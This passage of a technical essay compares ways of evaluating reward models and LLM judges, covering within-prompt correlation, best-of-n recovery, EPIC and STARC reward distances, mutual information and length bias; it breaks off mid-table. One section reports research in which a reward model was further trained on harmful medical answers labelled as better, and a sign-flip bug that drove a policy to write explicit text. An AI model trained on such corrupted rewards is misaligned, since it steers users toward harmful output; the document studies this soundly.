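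The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranked all five judges correctly by recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to say which measure ranks judges better. The results suggest that a pooled correlation can be a reasonable way to compare judges on the same prompts and answers, even though it exaggerates how well each judge chooses.

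Comparing pooled correlations from different data sets is much riskier. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg sampled four answers per prompt from a single model, as developers normally do for best-of-n. GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, higher than its 0.56 in the table, but its recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, that figure is very uncertain, although the within-prompt correlation of 0.29 also pointed to weak selection.

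The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation is smaller when answers to the same prompt differ more in gold reward. On 512 mathematics prompts from PPE, where each answer is either right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the gold reward came from differences between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Removing prompt averages does not correct for answers that are too easy to tell apart. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main study, pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, agreement on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. An evaluation for best-of-n therefore needs answers as similar in quality as the ones the judge will choose between, ideally several samples from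 the policy itself.

### Doubts about the main study

It is unclear which model produced the main study's scores. An earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), describes what appears to be the same data set, with the same five sources of answers, but its reference labels came from GPT-5 and its judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. It also reports that GPT-5 could not be run at temperature 0, the setting the main study gives for its GPT-5 judge.

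Two other results make the cheaper judge a plausible explanation. In the 40-prompt test, GPT-5 scored each answer separately and recovered 79.8%, far above the 21.0% in the main study. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, its pooled and within-prompt correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, almost the same as in the main study.

If the separate scores did come from GPT-4.1-nano, the main results are for a weak judge, and some of the improvement from direct comparison may come from switching to a stronger model. If GPT-5 also supplied the reference labels, direct comparison by GPT-5 partly measured its agreement with its own labels, and the main study used no human judgement of the answers. The mathematics of the split holds either way, and the five other judges show the same gap, but 21.0% is not a reliable estimate of how well GPT-5 selects answers.

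The study also covers only selection by a fixed judge, not policy training. The split should matter in policy training too, because some policy-gradient methods also discard differences between prompts. Filtering training data depends on those differences, so a pooled measure may be the right one for that use.

### EPIC and the equivalence of rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers had already dealt with a more general version of this problem. They study agents, such as robots, that take a series of actions. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less.

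Two reward functions can look very different and still have the same best policy. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that two reward functions always share a best policy if they differ only by potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over an episode, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and a term for the final state, which vanishes in long discounted episodes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged.

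A useful distance between reward functions should ignore such changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula estimates the potential of each state from average rewards and removes it, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards and converts it into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

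Now suppose that an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The state is the prompt, the action is the answer, and there are no later rewards, so γ can be set to 0. The formula becomes

C(R)(s, a) = R(s, a) − E[R(s, A)],

which is the score minus an average score for that prompt. With γ = 0, shaping itself reduces to subtracting an arbitrary number Φ(s) from every answer to a prompt, so this is exactly the kind of difference that EPIC should remove. Gleave and colleagues do not work through this case, but their definitions allow it. Keeping γ above 0 gives the same result, apart from a constant that has no effect on the correlation, if there is no reward after the answer.

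EPIC's average differs from the one used in within-prompt correlation because EPIC draws the random action A from the same distribution in every state. For a language model, that would mean scoring each prompt with answers written for other prompts. Suppose the answers to a medical question score 6 and 4, the answers to a request for a joke score 3 and 1, and off-topic answers score 0. In a large shared pool, nearly every answer is off-topic for any given prompt, so the average is close to 0, and subtracting it leaves the scores at about 6, 4, 3 and 1. Within-prompt correlation instead subtracts the average score of each prompt's own answers, which gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Taken literally, EPIC would ignore a constant added to the scores of all answers to one prompt, but it could still count other differences between prompts as agreement.

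Gleave and colleagues also tested the correlation between total rewards over whole episodes, which is the counterpart of pooled correlation. They pointed out that shaping can change this correlation arbitrarily if episodes start in different states, just as adding constants to the scores for each prompt did in the six-answer example. In a simple simulated task, the distance based on this correlation was 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, while the EPIC distance was below 0.001.

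### What the regret bound guarantees

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, the amount of gold reward lost by using the best policy for the proxy reward instead of the best policy for the gold reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖ measures the size of the gold reward. K compares the data used to calculate the distance with the behaviour of the two best policies. If one of those policies gives an answer half the time but that answer makes up only one in 10,000 of the test examples, K is at least 5,000.

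The bound shows that regret must approach zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to help with an ordinary reward model. Suppose ‖R‖ and the largest possible regret are both 1, K is 1 and γ is 0. The bound is then lower than the largest possible regret only if the distance is below 1/16, which requires a correlation above 0.992.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the importance of K with a task in which an agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their reward function Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote point, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random movements, smaller than that of any learned reward in the experiment. But a policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397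 when measured on a mixture of random and expert movements, which visited the remote point more often. The same could happen to a reward model that scores ordinary answers accurately but greatly overrates a rare kind of nonsense.

### DARD and STARC

Another problem with EPIC's random states is that they include impossible events, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, as Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) observed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. A learned reward function's values for these events are unreliable because it wasn't trained on anything similar. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. In two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

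For one prompt and one answer, DARD's formula also reduces to R(s, a) − E[R(s, A)]. The implausible events here are off-topic answers. DARD changes how next states are sampled but not how actions are sampled, so it does not remove these answers.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) defined STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions. These distances remove every difference that has no effect on the ranking of policies, divide what is left by its size, and then compare the results. One way to do the first step is to subtract, for each state, the average reward that a chosen policy would get from there. For single answers, this is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt, which within-prompt correlation also subtracts. So if the policy gives every possible answer some probability, putting the within-prompt correlation into the Pearson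 distance formula gives a STARC distance. The corresponding step in information theory is to use conditional mutual information, which treats the prompt as known.

Skalse and colleagues also criticised EPIC's bound for measuring regret relative to ‖R‖. If the gold rewards for a prompt's two answers are 1,000 and 1,001, ‖R‖ is at least 1,000, but choosing the worse answer loses only 1 point. STARC instead compares the loss with the difference in reward between the best and worst possible policies. Its bound also covers any pair of policies, so it applies even when training stops before finding the best one. Skalse and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, both proportional to the STARC distance. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret, whereas EPIC can give a positive distance between reward functions that rank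 all policies identically.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same general form. A language model has vastly more possible answers, and the constants in STARC's bounds can depend on the environment. An overrated answer that the policy gives once in a million samples would have almost no effect on a within-prompt correlation measured on those samples.

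## What does it mean for a reward model to be informative?

Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin better than half the time, but a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is fairly predictable. Entropy measures this unpredictability. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a coin flip is 1 bit if the coin is fair, 0.81 bits if it lands heads 75% of the time, 0.47 bits if it lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 if it always lands the same way. For a quantity with more than two possible values, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the values, where p is the probability of each value.

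### From entropy to mutual information

Suppose a benchmark shows pairs of answers in random order, so the first answer is the better one half the time. Before anyone consults the reward model, the uncertainty about which answer is better is 1 bit. If the reward model picks the better answer with probability p, wherever that answer appears in the pair, then an observer who sees its pick has H(p) bits of uncertainty left. Mutual information is the reduction:

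I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S) = 1 − H(p).

Here G is the better answer, S is the reward model's pick, and H(G | S) is the average entropy of G that remains after an observer learns S.

| Accuracy | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

An accuracy of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, but it provides less than a fifth of the information that perfect accuracy does. Going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. The formula is symmetric around 50%, so a reward model that is right 10% of the time provides as much information as one that is right 90% of the time.

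The formula requires errors to be equally common whether the better answer comes first or second. A scalar reward model meets this condition when the order is random, because it gives an answer the same score in either position. A generative judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If it is always right when the first answer is better and right half the time when the second is better, its accuracy is 75%. But it provides 0.31 bits, not the 0.19 given by the formula, because it is always right when it picks the second answer.

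The size of the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers can provide information beyond which answer it prefers. Suppose the gap is large in half of all pairs, where the model is right 95% of the time, and small in the other half, where it is right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%, so its picks alone provide 0.19 bits per pair. An observer who also sees whether the gap is large gets 0.36 bits, the average of 0.71 bits for large gaps and 0.01 bits for small ones.

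Human disagreement limits mutual information just as it limits accuracy. If 75% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every pair, even a reward model that always identifies the more popular answer provides only 0.19 bits of information about a single rater's vote.

### Information beyond the prompt

The same definition applies to single answers, with G as the quality of an answer and S as its score. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 90% good answers, and the other half are hard, with 10%. A reward model that gives 1 to every answer to an easy prompt and 0 to every answer to a hard one provides 0.53 bits about whether an answer is good, but only by indicating whether the prompt is easy or hard.

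Conditional mutual information leaves out what the prompt already reveals:

I(S; G | X) = H(G | X) − H(G | S, X),

where X is the prompt. It is the mutual information within each prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example it is zero, because every answer to a given prompt has the same score. Like within-prompt correlation, this is the version that matters for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

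Conditioning on the prompt can also increase mutual information. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common for every prompt. On half of the prompts, a reward model gives 3 to good answers and 2 to bad ones, and on the other half it gives 2 to good answers and 1 to bad ones. Half of all answers receive a 2, and if we don't know the prompt, these are equally likely to be good or bad, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits. If we know the prompt, we can tell from any score whether the answer is good, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Only the conditional measure reflects that the reward model always scores good answers above bad ones for the same prompt.

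Researchers can also condition on other things an observer already knows. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu et al., 2024) evaluated machine-written peer reviews and conditioned on the abstract of the reviewed paper, so that a review would not score well merely for repeating it.

### Why recoding a score adds no information

The data-processing inequality states that no transformation of a score can increase its mutual information with the gold reward:

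I(f(S); G) ≤ I(S; G).

The transformation f may even be random, provided it has no other access to G (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*). Doubling every score or reversing the scale leaves mutual information unchanged, because an observer could undo the change. Rounding can reduce it by merging different scores. In the example with large and small leads, keeping only the reward model's picks cuts the information from 0.36 to 0.19 bits.

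The inequality does not cover transformations that use new evidence. When Landesberg recalibrated judges' scores using both the scores and answer length, the length could add information because it was a second input. Averaging several separate verdicts from the same judge can also help, because each verdict is a new observation.

The inequality also applies to the reward model. A reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer, so the score cannot contain more information about the gold reward than the text does. Reward models are useful because their scores are much easier to use than the text.

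### Blackwell's order

Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty, but a developer usually wants to know whether the signal leads to better decisions. The statistician David Blackwell connected information to decisions in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A by adding noise or discarding detail, without any further information about the truth. By Blackwell's theorem, every decision-maker who uses signals optimally then does at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision and its payoffs.

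*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument that if B is a garbling of A, then A is at least as good as B for every possible decision. Anyone who has A can add the noise that turns it into B and then act exactly as they would have with B. Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every possible decision, then B must be a garbling of A, though this is much harder to prove.

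An example in the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) can be read as a case of two judges. Each judge picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. One judge's verdict is a garbling of both verdicts, because anyone who has both can ignore one. The judges agree on 62.5% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, each answer is equally likely to be better. Two judges together provide 0.33 bits of information about which answer is better, compared with 0.19 for one judge.

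However, the second judge doesn't help someone who only has to pick an answer. The chance of picking the better one is 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 50%, which is still 75%. Blackwell's theorem guarantees only that extra information does no harm to someone who uses it optimally. The second verdict would help with a different decision, such as which pairs to send to a human expert.

### Signals that Blackwell's order cannot rank

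Often, neither of two signals is a garbling of the other. *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) compares a signal that is always available with a more accurate one that is blank half the time. Suppose judge A always picks an answer and is right 75% of the time, while judge B declares a tie on a random half of the pairs and is right on 90% of the rest.

A developer could use either judge to choose answers, breaking ties at random. The developer could also use either judge to label pairs for training, where a correct label might score 1 point and a wrong label −4, and the developer can leave a pair unlabelled for 0.

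| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Accuracy when choosing answers | 75% | 70% |
| Average payoff from labelling | 0 | 0.25 |

Judge A is better for choosing answers but useless for labelling. Using its labels would lose the developer 0.25 points per pair on average, so it is better to leave every pair unlabelled. Neither judge is better for both uses, so Blackwell's order does not rank them.

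Kim and Obara also proved a limit on how much worse one signal can be than another. In this example, it guarantees that judge B provides at least 80% of judge A's benefit over having no judge, whatever the decision. There is no such guarantee for judge A, because it provides no benefit in labelling.

A signal can also have more mutual information because it reveals something irrelevant to the decision. An example from Rauh and colleagues can be applied to choosing between two answers. The answers are equally good in 37.5% of pairs, the first is better in another 37.5%, and the second is better in the remaining 25%. One signal provides 0.31 bits about which case applies, and another provides 0.66 bits. Yet a person using the 0.31-bit signal picks a strictly better answer in 50% of all pairs, compared with 37.5% for the 0.66-bit signal. The 0.66-bit signal is good at detecting ties, where the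 choice makes no difference.

### The choice built into mutual information

Mutual information gives every signal a number, so it can rank any two. The data-processing inequality ensures that it never ranks a garbling above the original signal. Cheng and Kim (2024) call this kind of consistency the most fundamental requirement on an information measure in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*. But many measures meet this requirement, and they can rank two signals differently when Blackwell's order leaves them unranked.

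Choosing mutual information gives priority to one decision problem, in which a forecaster states a probability for each outcome and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. Mutual information is the average improvement in this score from seeing the signal. Judge B gets credit under this score for being reliable when it does pick an answer, whereas someone who has to choose an answer every time would prefer judge A.

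The size of a difference in bits also depends on this choice. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* that Blackwell's order can show which signal is better but not by how much.

In 1988 the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order that ranks more pairs of signals, because it considers only decisions in which higher quality favours a higher action, such as giving an answer more weight in training. Cheng and Kim proved that mutual information is consistent with this order too. But the order applies only if a higher score is always evidence of higher quality, which is not true of a reward model that gives its highest scores to a rare kind of nonsense.

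### Total-variation mutual information

Another measure, total-variation mutual information, is based on a simpler task. A critic sees a judge's verdict next to a gold label and has to tell whether both belong to the same pair of answers (a matched case) or the label comes from a different pair chosen at random (a shuffled case).

The true-positive rate is the share of matched cases that the critic calls matched, and the false-positive rate is the share of shuffled cases that it calls matched. Total-variation mutual information is the largest difference between these rates that any critic can achieve. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, notes that the difference for any particular critic is therefore a lower bound. The measure can also be written as

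I_TV(S; G) = ½ Σ |P(s, g) − P(s)P(g)|,

where the sum runs over all combinations of score s and gold label g.

For judge A, the best critic answers "matched" whenever the verdict and label agree. They agree in 75% of matched cases and 50% of shuffled ones, so the total-variation mutual information is 0.25. For judge B it is 0.20. This measure therefore ranks judge A above judge B, the reverse of their ranking by ordinary mutual information.

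When two labels are equally common, total-variation mutual information equals the best accuracy that an observer who must choose an answer every time could achieve with the signal, minus the 50% they could achieve without it. Its maximum in this case is 0.5, because even perfect verdicts agree with half of the shuffled labels. Like ordinary mutual information, it is as high for a reward model that reliably prefers the worse answer as for one that equally reliably prefers the better answer.

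In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), a language model serves as the critic and compares whole texts, such as two summaries. Matched texts are about the same source document, and shuffled texts are about different ones. A critic could tell these apart just by recognising the topic, so measuring information that helps in choosing between answers to one prompt would require shuffling among the answers to that prompt.

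### Usable information

All of these measures assume an observer who knows the exact relationship between scores and quality and can exploit any pattern in it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with this assumption. An intercepted message in principle contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing.

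Xu and colleagues therefore defined usable information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply:

I_V(S → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | S).

Both terms use log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a prediction gave to the true outcome. H_V(G | S) is the lowest average log loss a rule in V can achieve with the score, and H_V(G) is the lowest a rule in V can achieve without the score. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

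Processing a signal can increase its usable information about a target, but not its mutual information with that target. Decrypting a message lets an ordinary reader use its contents, and a reward model does something similar when it turns a long answer into a score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a signal can have high mutual information but low usable information if its relationship to the target is highly nonlinear.

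V can represent how developers use reward models. Best-of-n, for example, always treats a higher score as better. To match this, V could contain only rules under which a larger lead in score never makes an answer less likely to be the better one, including rules that ignore the scores. A reward model that ranked every pair backwards would provide 1 bit of mutual information but no usable information under this V.

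Usable information can also show which features of an answer a model relies on. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, T5-base, to predict which of two Reddit comments users had preferred. The comments provided 0.117 bits of usable information, and the difference in their lengths alone provided 0.066 bits.

### Log loss as a lower bound

Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, but any prediction rule gives a lower bound on it. No rule that uses only the score can have an expected log loss below H(G | S), so

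I(S; G) ≥ H(G) − L,

where L is the rule's expected log loss. For pairs in random order, H(G) is 1 bit and the bound is 1 − L. Developers should estimate L on held-out pairs, meaning pairs that they did not use for training. On its training data, a reward model may have memorised the labels, which would make the loss misleadingly low. Even on held-out pairs, the estimate has some sampling error.

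Most developers already have the number they need, which is the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out data. It is a log loss in natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. A loss of 0.55 becomes 0.79 bits, which means the scores provide at least 0.21 bits about the preferences. This is also a lower bound on the conditional mutual information, because the answers are in random order and the prompt alone gives no information about which comes first.

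The bound can be far too low if the reward model is badly calibrated. Suppose three reward models are each right on 75% of pairs, and each assigns the same confidence to all its picks, but that confidence differs between the models.

| Stated confidence | Log loss (bits) | Lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The true mutual information is 0.19 bits in all three cases. A negative lower bound is correct but useless, since mutual information is never below zero. Here a developer could recover the full 0.19 bits by multiplying all scores by a constant chosen on separate data.

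Log loss also shows how much each pair contributes to the estimate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that a single case's contribution can be negative, which happens when the prediction would have been better without the signal. If a reward model states 99% confidence on every pair, each correct pick adds 0.99 bits compared with a 50% guess, and each wrong pick subtracts 5.64 bits. The model would have to be right on more than 85% of pairs for the bound to be above zero.

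## When do mutual information and correlation give different verdicts?

Mutual information and correlation always agree in one simple case. Suppose that, for the answers to one prompt, scores and gold rewards follow a joint normal distribution: each has a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line plus noise. If their Pearson correlation ρ is positive, then

I(S; G) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

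pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) uses the first formula to check its method of estimating mutual information from samples. The second formula comes from comparing two answers. The differences in their scores and in their gold rewards also have correlation ρ, and the reward model ranks the answers correctly when both differences have the same sign. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) gives the probability that both are positive as ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Both are negative equally often, so accuracy is twice that, or ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

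*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists similar formulas for the rank correlations, (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) for Spearman and (2/π) arcsin(ρ) for Kendall.

| Pearson ρ | Mutual information | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.05 bits | 58.7% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.47 | 0.18 bits | 65.6% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 bits | 85.6% | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Every column rises with ρ, so all five measures put reward models in the same order. They differ only in how large they make the differences look. Going from 0.27 to 0.47 more than triples the mutual information but adds only 7 points of accuracy. (These bits are about the gold reward of one answer, so they are not comparable with bits about which of two answers is better.)

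Real reward models only roughly fit the assumption that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used this assumption to calculate how accuracy should relate to the share of the proxy gain that is also a gain in gold reward. In their best-of-n experiments, the results for some reward models were far from the predicted curve.

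Mutual information and Pearson correlation can disagree when scores are put on a nonlinear scale. If ρ is 0.9 and a developer replaces every standardised score s with exp(s), the Pearson correlation falls to 0.69, while mutual information, accuracy and the rank correlations stay the same. The reward model would then have a lower Pearson correlation than one with normal scores and a ρ of 0.8, although it ranks answers better.

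### Four reward models and two prompts

Larger disagreements appear in a small example with two prompts and four answers to each.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Model A | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Model B | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Model C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Model D | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |

Model A gives higher scores to prompts with better answers, but gives every answer to the same prompt the same score. Model B ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly, but its scores don't reflect differences in answer quality between prompts. Model C reverses B's rankings, and Model D multiplies B's scores by 0.01.

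| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.87 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Within-prompt correlation | undefined | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mutual information, prompt unknown | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information, prompt known | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Best-of-4 recovery | 0% | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Reward variance (per prompt) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.000125 |

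The eight gold rewards are equally likely, so an observer starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. A score from A identifies the prompt and leaves four possible gold rewards, or 2 bits, so it provides 1 bit. A score of 4 from B leaves two possible gold rewards, 8 and 4, or 1 bit, so it provides 2 bits. An observer who already knows the prompt starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and B's score removes all of it while A's score removes none.

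Pooled correlation is much higher for A than for B, although A is useless for choosing answers. Mutual information is higher for B even when the observer does not know the prompt, but only because there are just two prompts. If there were eight prompts whose gold rewards did not overlap, and A gave each prompt a different score, A would provide 3 bits and B still only 2. Conditional mutual information would be 0 bits for A and 2 bits for B however many prompts there were.

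B and D differ only in reward variance, so best-of-4 picks the same answers with either. But with a KL penalty of λ = 0.5, the ideal policy under B multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by about 400, compared with 1.06 under D.

### Mutual information ignores the sign

Model C has the same mutual information as model B, since reversing a scale loses no information. For jointly normal variables, the formula for mutual information uses ρ², so correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 give the same result. Yet best-of-4 with model C picks the worst answer to both prompts.

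Something like model C has occurred in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward during training. The flipped reward contained exactly as much information about the human raters' preferences as the correct one, but it rewarded the policy for text they disliked. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

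Ten labelled pairs are enough to detect a complete reversal like model C's, because a reward model that guesses at random would get all ten wrong only once in 1,024 tries. The developer can then multiply model C's scores by −1 to get model B.

A reversal confined to some prompts is harder to find. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as better. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer labelled as better. They tested all three models on 799 pairs, each with a sound and a harmful answer, covering eight kinds of advice such as legal, financial and medical. The information column below is 1 − H(p), calculated from their results, ignoring any ties.

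| Reward model | Sound answer scores higher | Average lead of sound answer | Information per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 37.1 | 1 bit |
| Trained on politeness | 90.5% | 3.0 | 0.55 bits |
| Trained on harmful advice | 12.4% | −2.6 | 0.46 bits |

The last two models are almost equally good by mutual information, but their accuracy shows that one is fairly reliable and the other usually ranks the harmful answer higher. The politeness model also has a milder form of D's problem, because its leads shrank by more than 90% while most of its rankings stayed correct.

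A general benchmark would have given little warning. The model trained on harmful medical advice scored 78.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 83.8% for the original, and still beat another unmodified Skywork model. Reversing all its scores would correct most of its rankings of advice but would not repair the model. On pairs of answers to eight broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it still preferred the sound answer about 83% of the time, and a reversal would make those rankings wrong.

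The division is not strictly between information and correlation, because some correlation coefficients also ignore the sign. One of the measures that Wen and colleagues tested is Chatterjee's ξ. It sorts the n answers to a prompt by gold reward and adds up the jumps in score rank R from each answer to the next:

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |R_(i+1) − R_i| / (n² − 1).

A score that follows the gold reward closely makes small jumps, whether it goes up or down. For models B and C, all three jumps have size 1, so ξ is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4 for both.

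### Scores that rise and then fall with quality

Length is an easily computed score that often contains information about quality. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025), four language models answered each question 20 times, reasoning at length before each answer. For a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model on three mathematics competitions, a randomly chosen answer was correct 47.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the answer with the longest reasoning and 63.4% for the one with the shortest. Length behaved like model C here, since maximising it lowered accuracy and minimising it raised accuracy.

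Reversing the score does not always work well, because very short reasoning can also be bad. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length. One model's accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer on a set of competition problems and at the fourth-shortest on a set of school problems, then declined. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found the same rise and fall in three families of reasoning models, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a consistent result.

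Some of these curves partly reflect question difficulty. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found a similar curve in a small fact-checking model, but cautioned that length was not the cause, since harder cases had longer reasoning. Comparing answers to the same question, as Hassid and colleagues did, removes the effect of difficulty.

A score that rises and then falls as quality increases can make every measure discussed so far misleading. Suppose a prompt has five answers, and a reward model scores each one by its word count.

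| Words (score) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Each length corresponds to one gold reward, so the score provides all 2.32 bits of available information. The longest answer has a gold reward of 3, while a random choice averages 5 and the best answer has 8, so recovery is −67%. The Pearson correlation of 0.31 and pairwise accuracy of 70% nevertheless suggest a weak but useful reward model.

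The harm depends on how many answers the developer chooses from. If two of the five answers are drawn at random, the longer one has an average gold reward of 5.5, which is better than a random choice. The longest of three averages 4.9, the longest of four 4.0 and the longest of all five 3.0. Pairwise accuracy describes the choice between two answers, where length helps, so it doesn't show what happens with five.

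Reward models trained on human preferences learn to treat length as a sign of quality. This has some basis, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward scores rose with length and that policy-gradient training made answers clearly longer in all of its settings. The effect may have limits, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens. Past that point, the scores would neither push the policy towards longer answers nor penalise them.

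### Which changes affect which measure

The table below shows which of five changes to the scores can alter each measure. A prompt-level shift adds a constant to every score for one prompt. An increasing transformation is a nonlinear function, such as exp(s), that keeps all scores in the same order. The last row is the Bradley–Terry training loss, measured on held-out pairs.

| Measure | Multiply by a positive constant | Increasing transformation | Reversal | Prompt-level shift | Rounding |
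|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within-prompt correlation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pairwise accuracy | No | No | Yes | No | If it creates ties |
| Mutual information | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional mutual information | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Best-of-n recovery | No | No | Yes | No | If it creates ties at the top |
| Reward variance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
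| Bradley–Terry loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No other measure in the table matches recovery exactly, but pairwise accuracy comes closest, which is one reason to prefer it for best-of-n. For example, adding 4 to model B's scores for the first prompt raises the pooled correlation from 0.49 to 1 and the mutual information from 2 bits to 3, but it doesn't improve recovery, because B already picked the best answer to both prompts.

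Rounding affects almost every measure, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to the harm. Suppose a developer reduces model B's scores to two levels. One version gives 1 to the best two answers to each prompt and 0 to the others, and another gives 1 only to the best answer.

| | Best two score 1 | Best one scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
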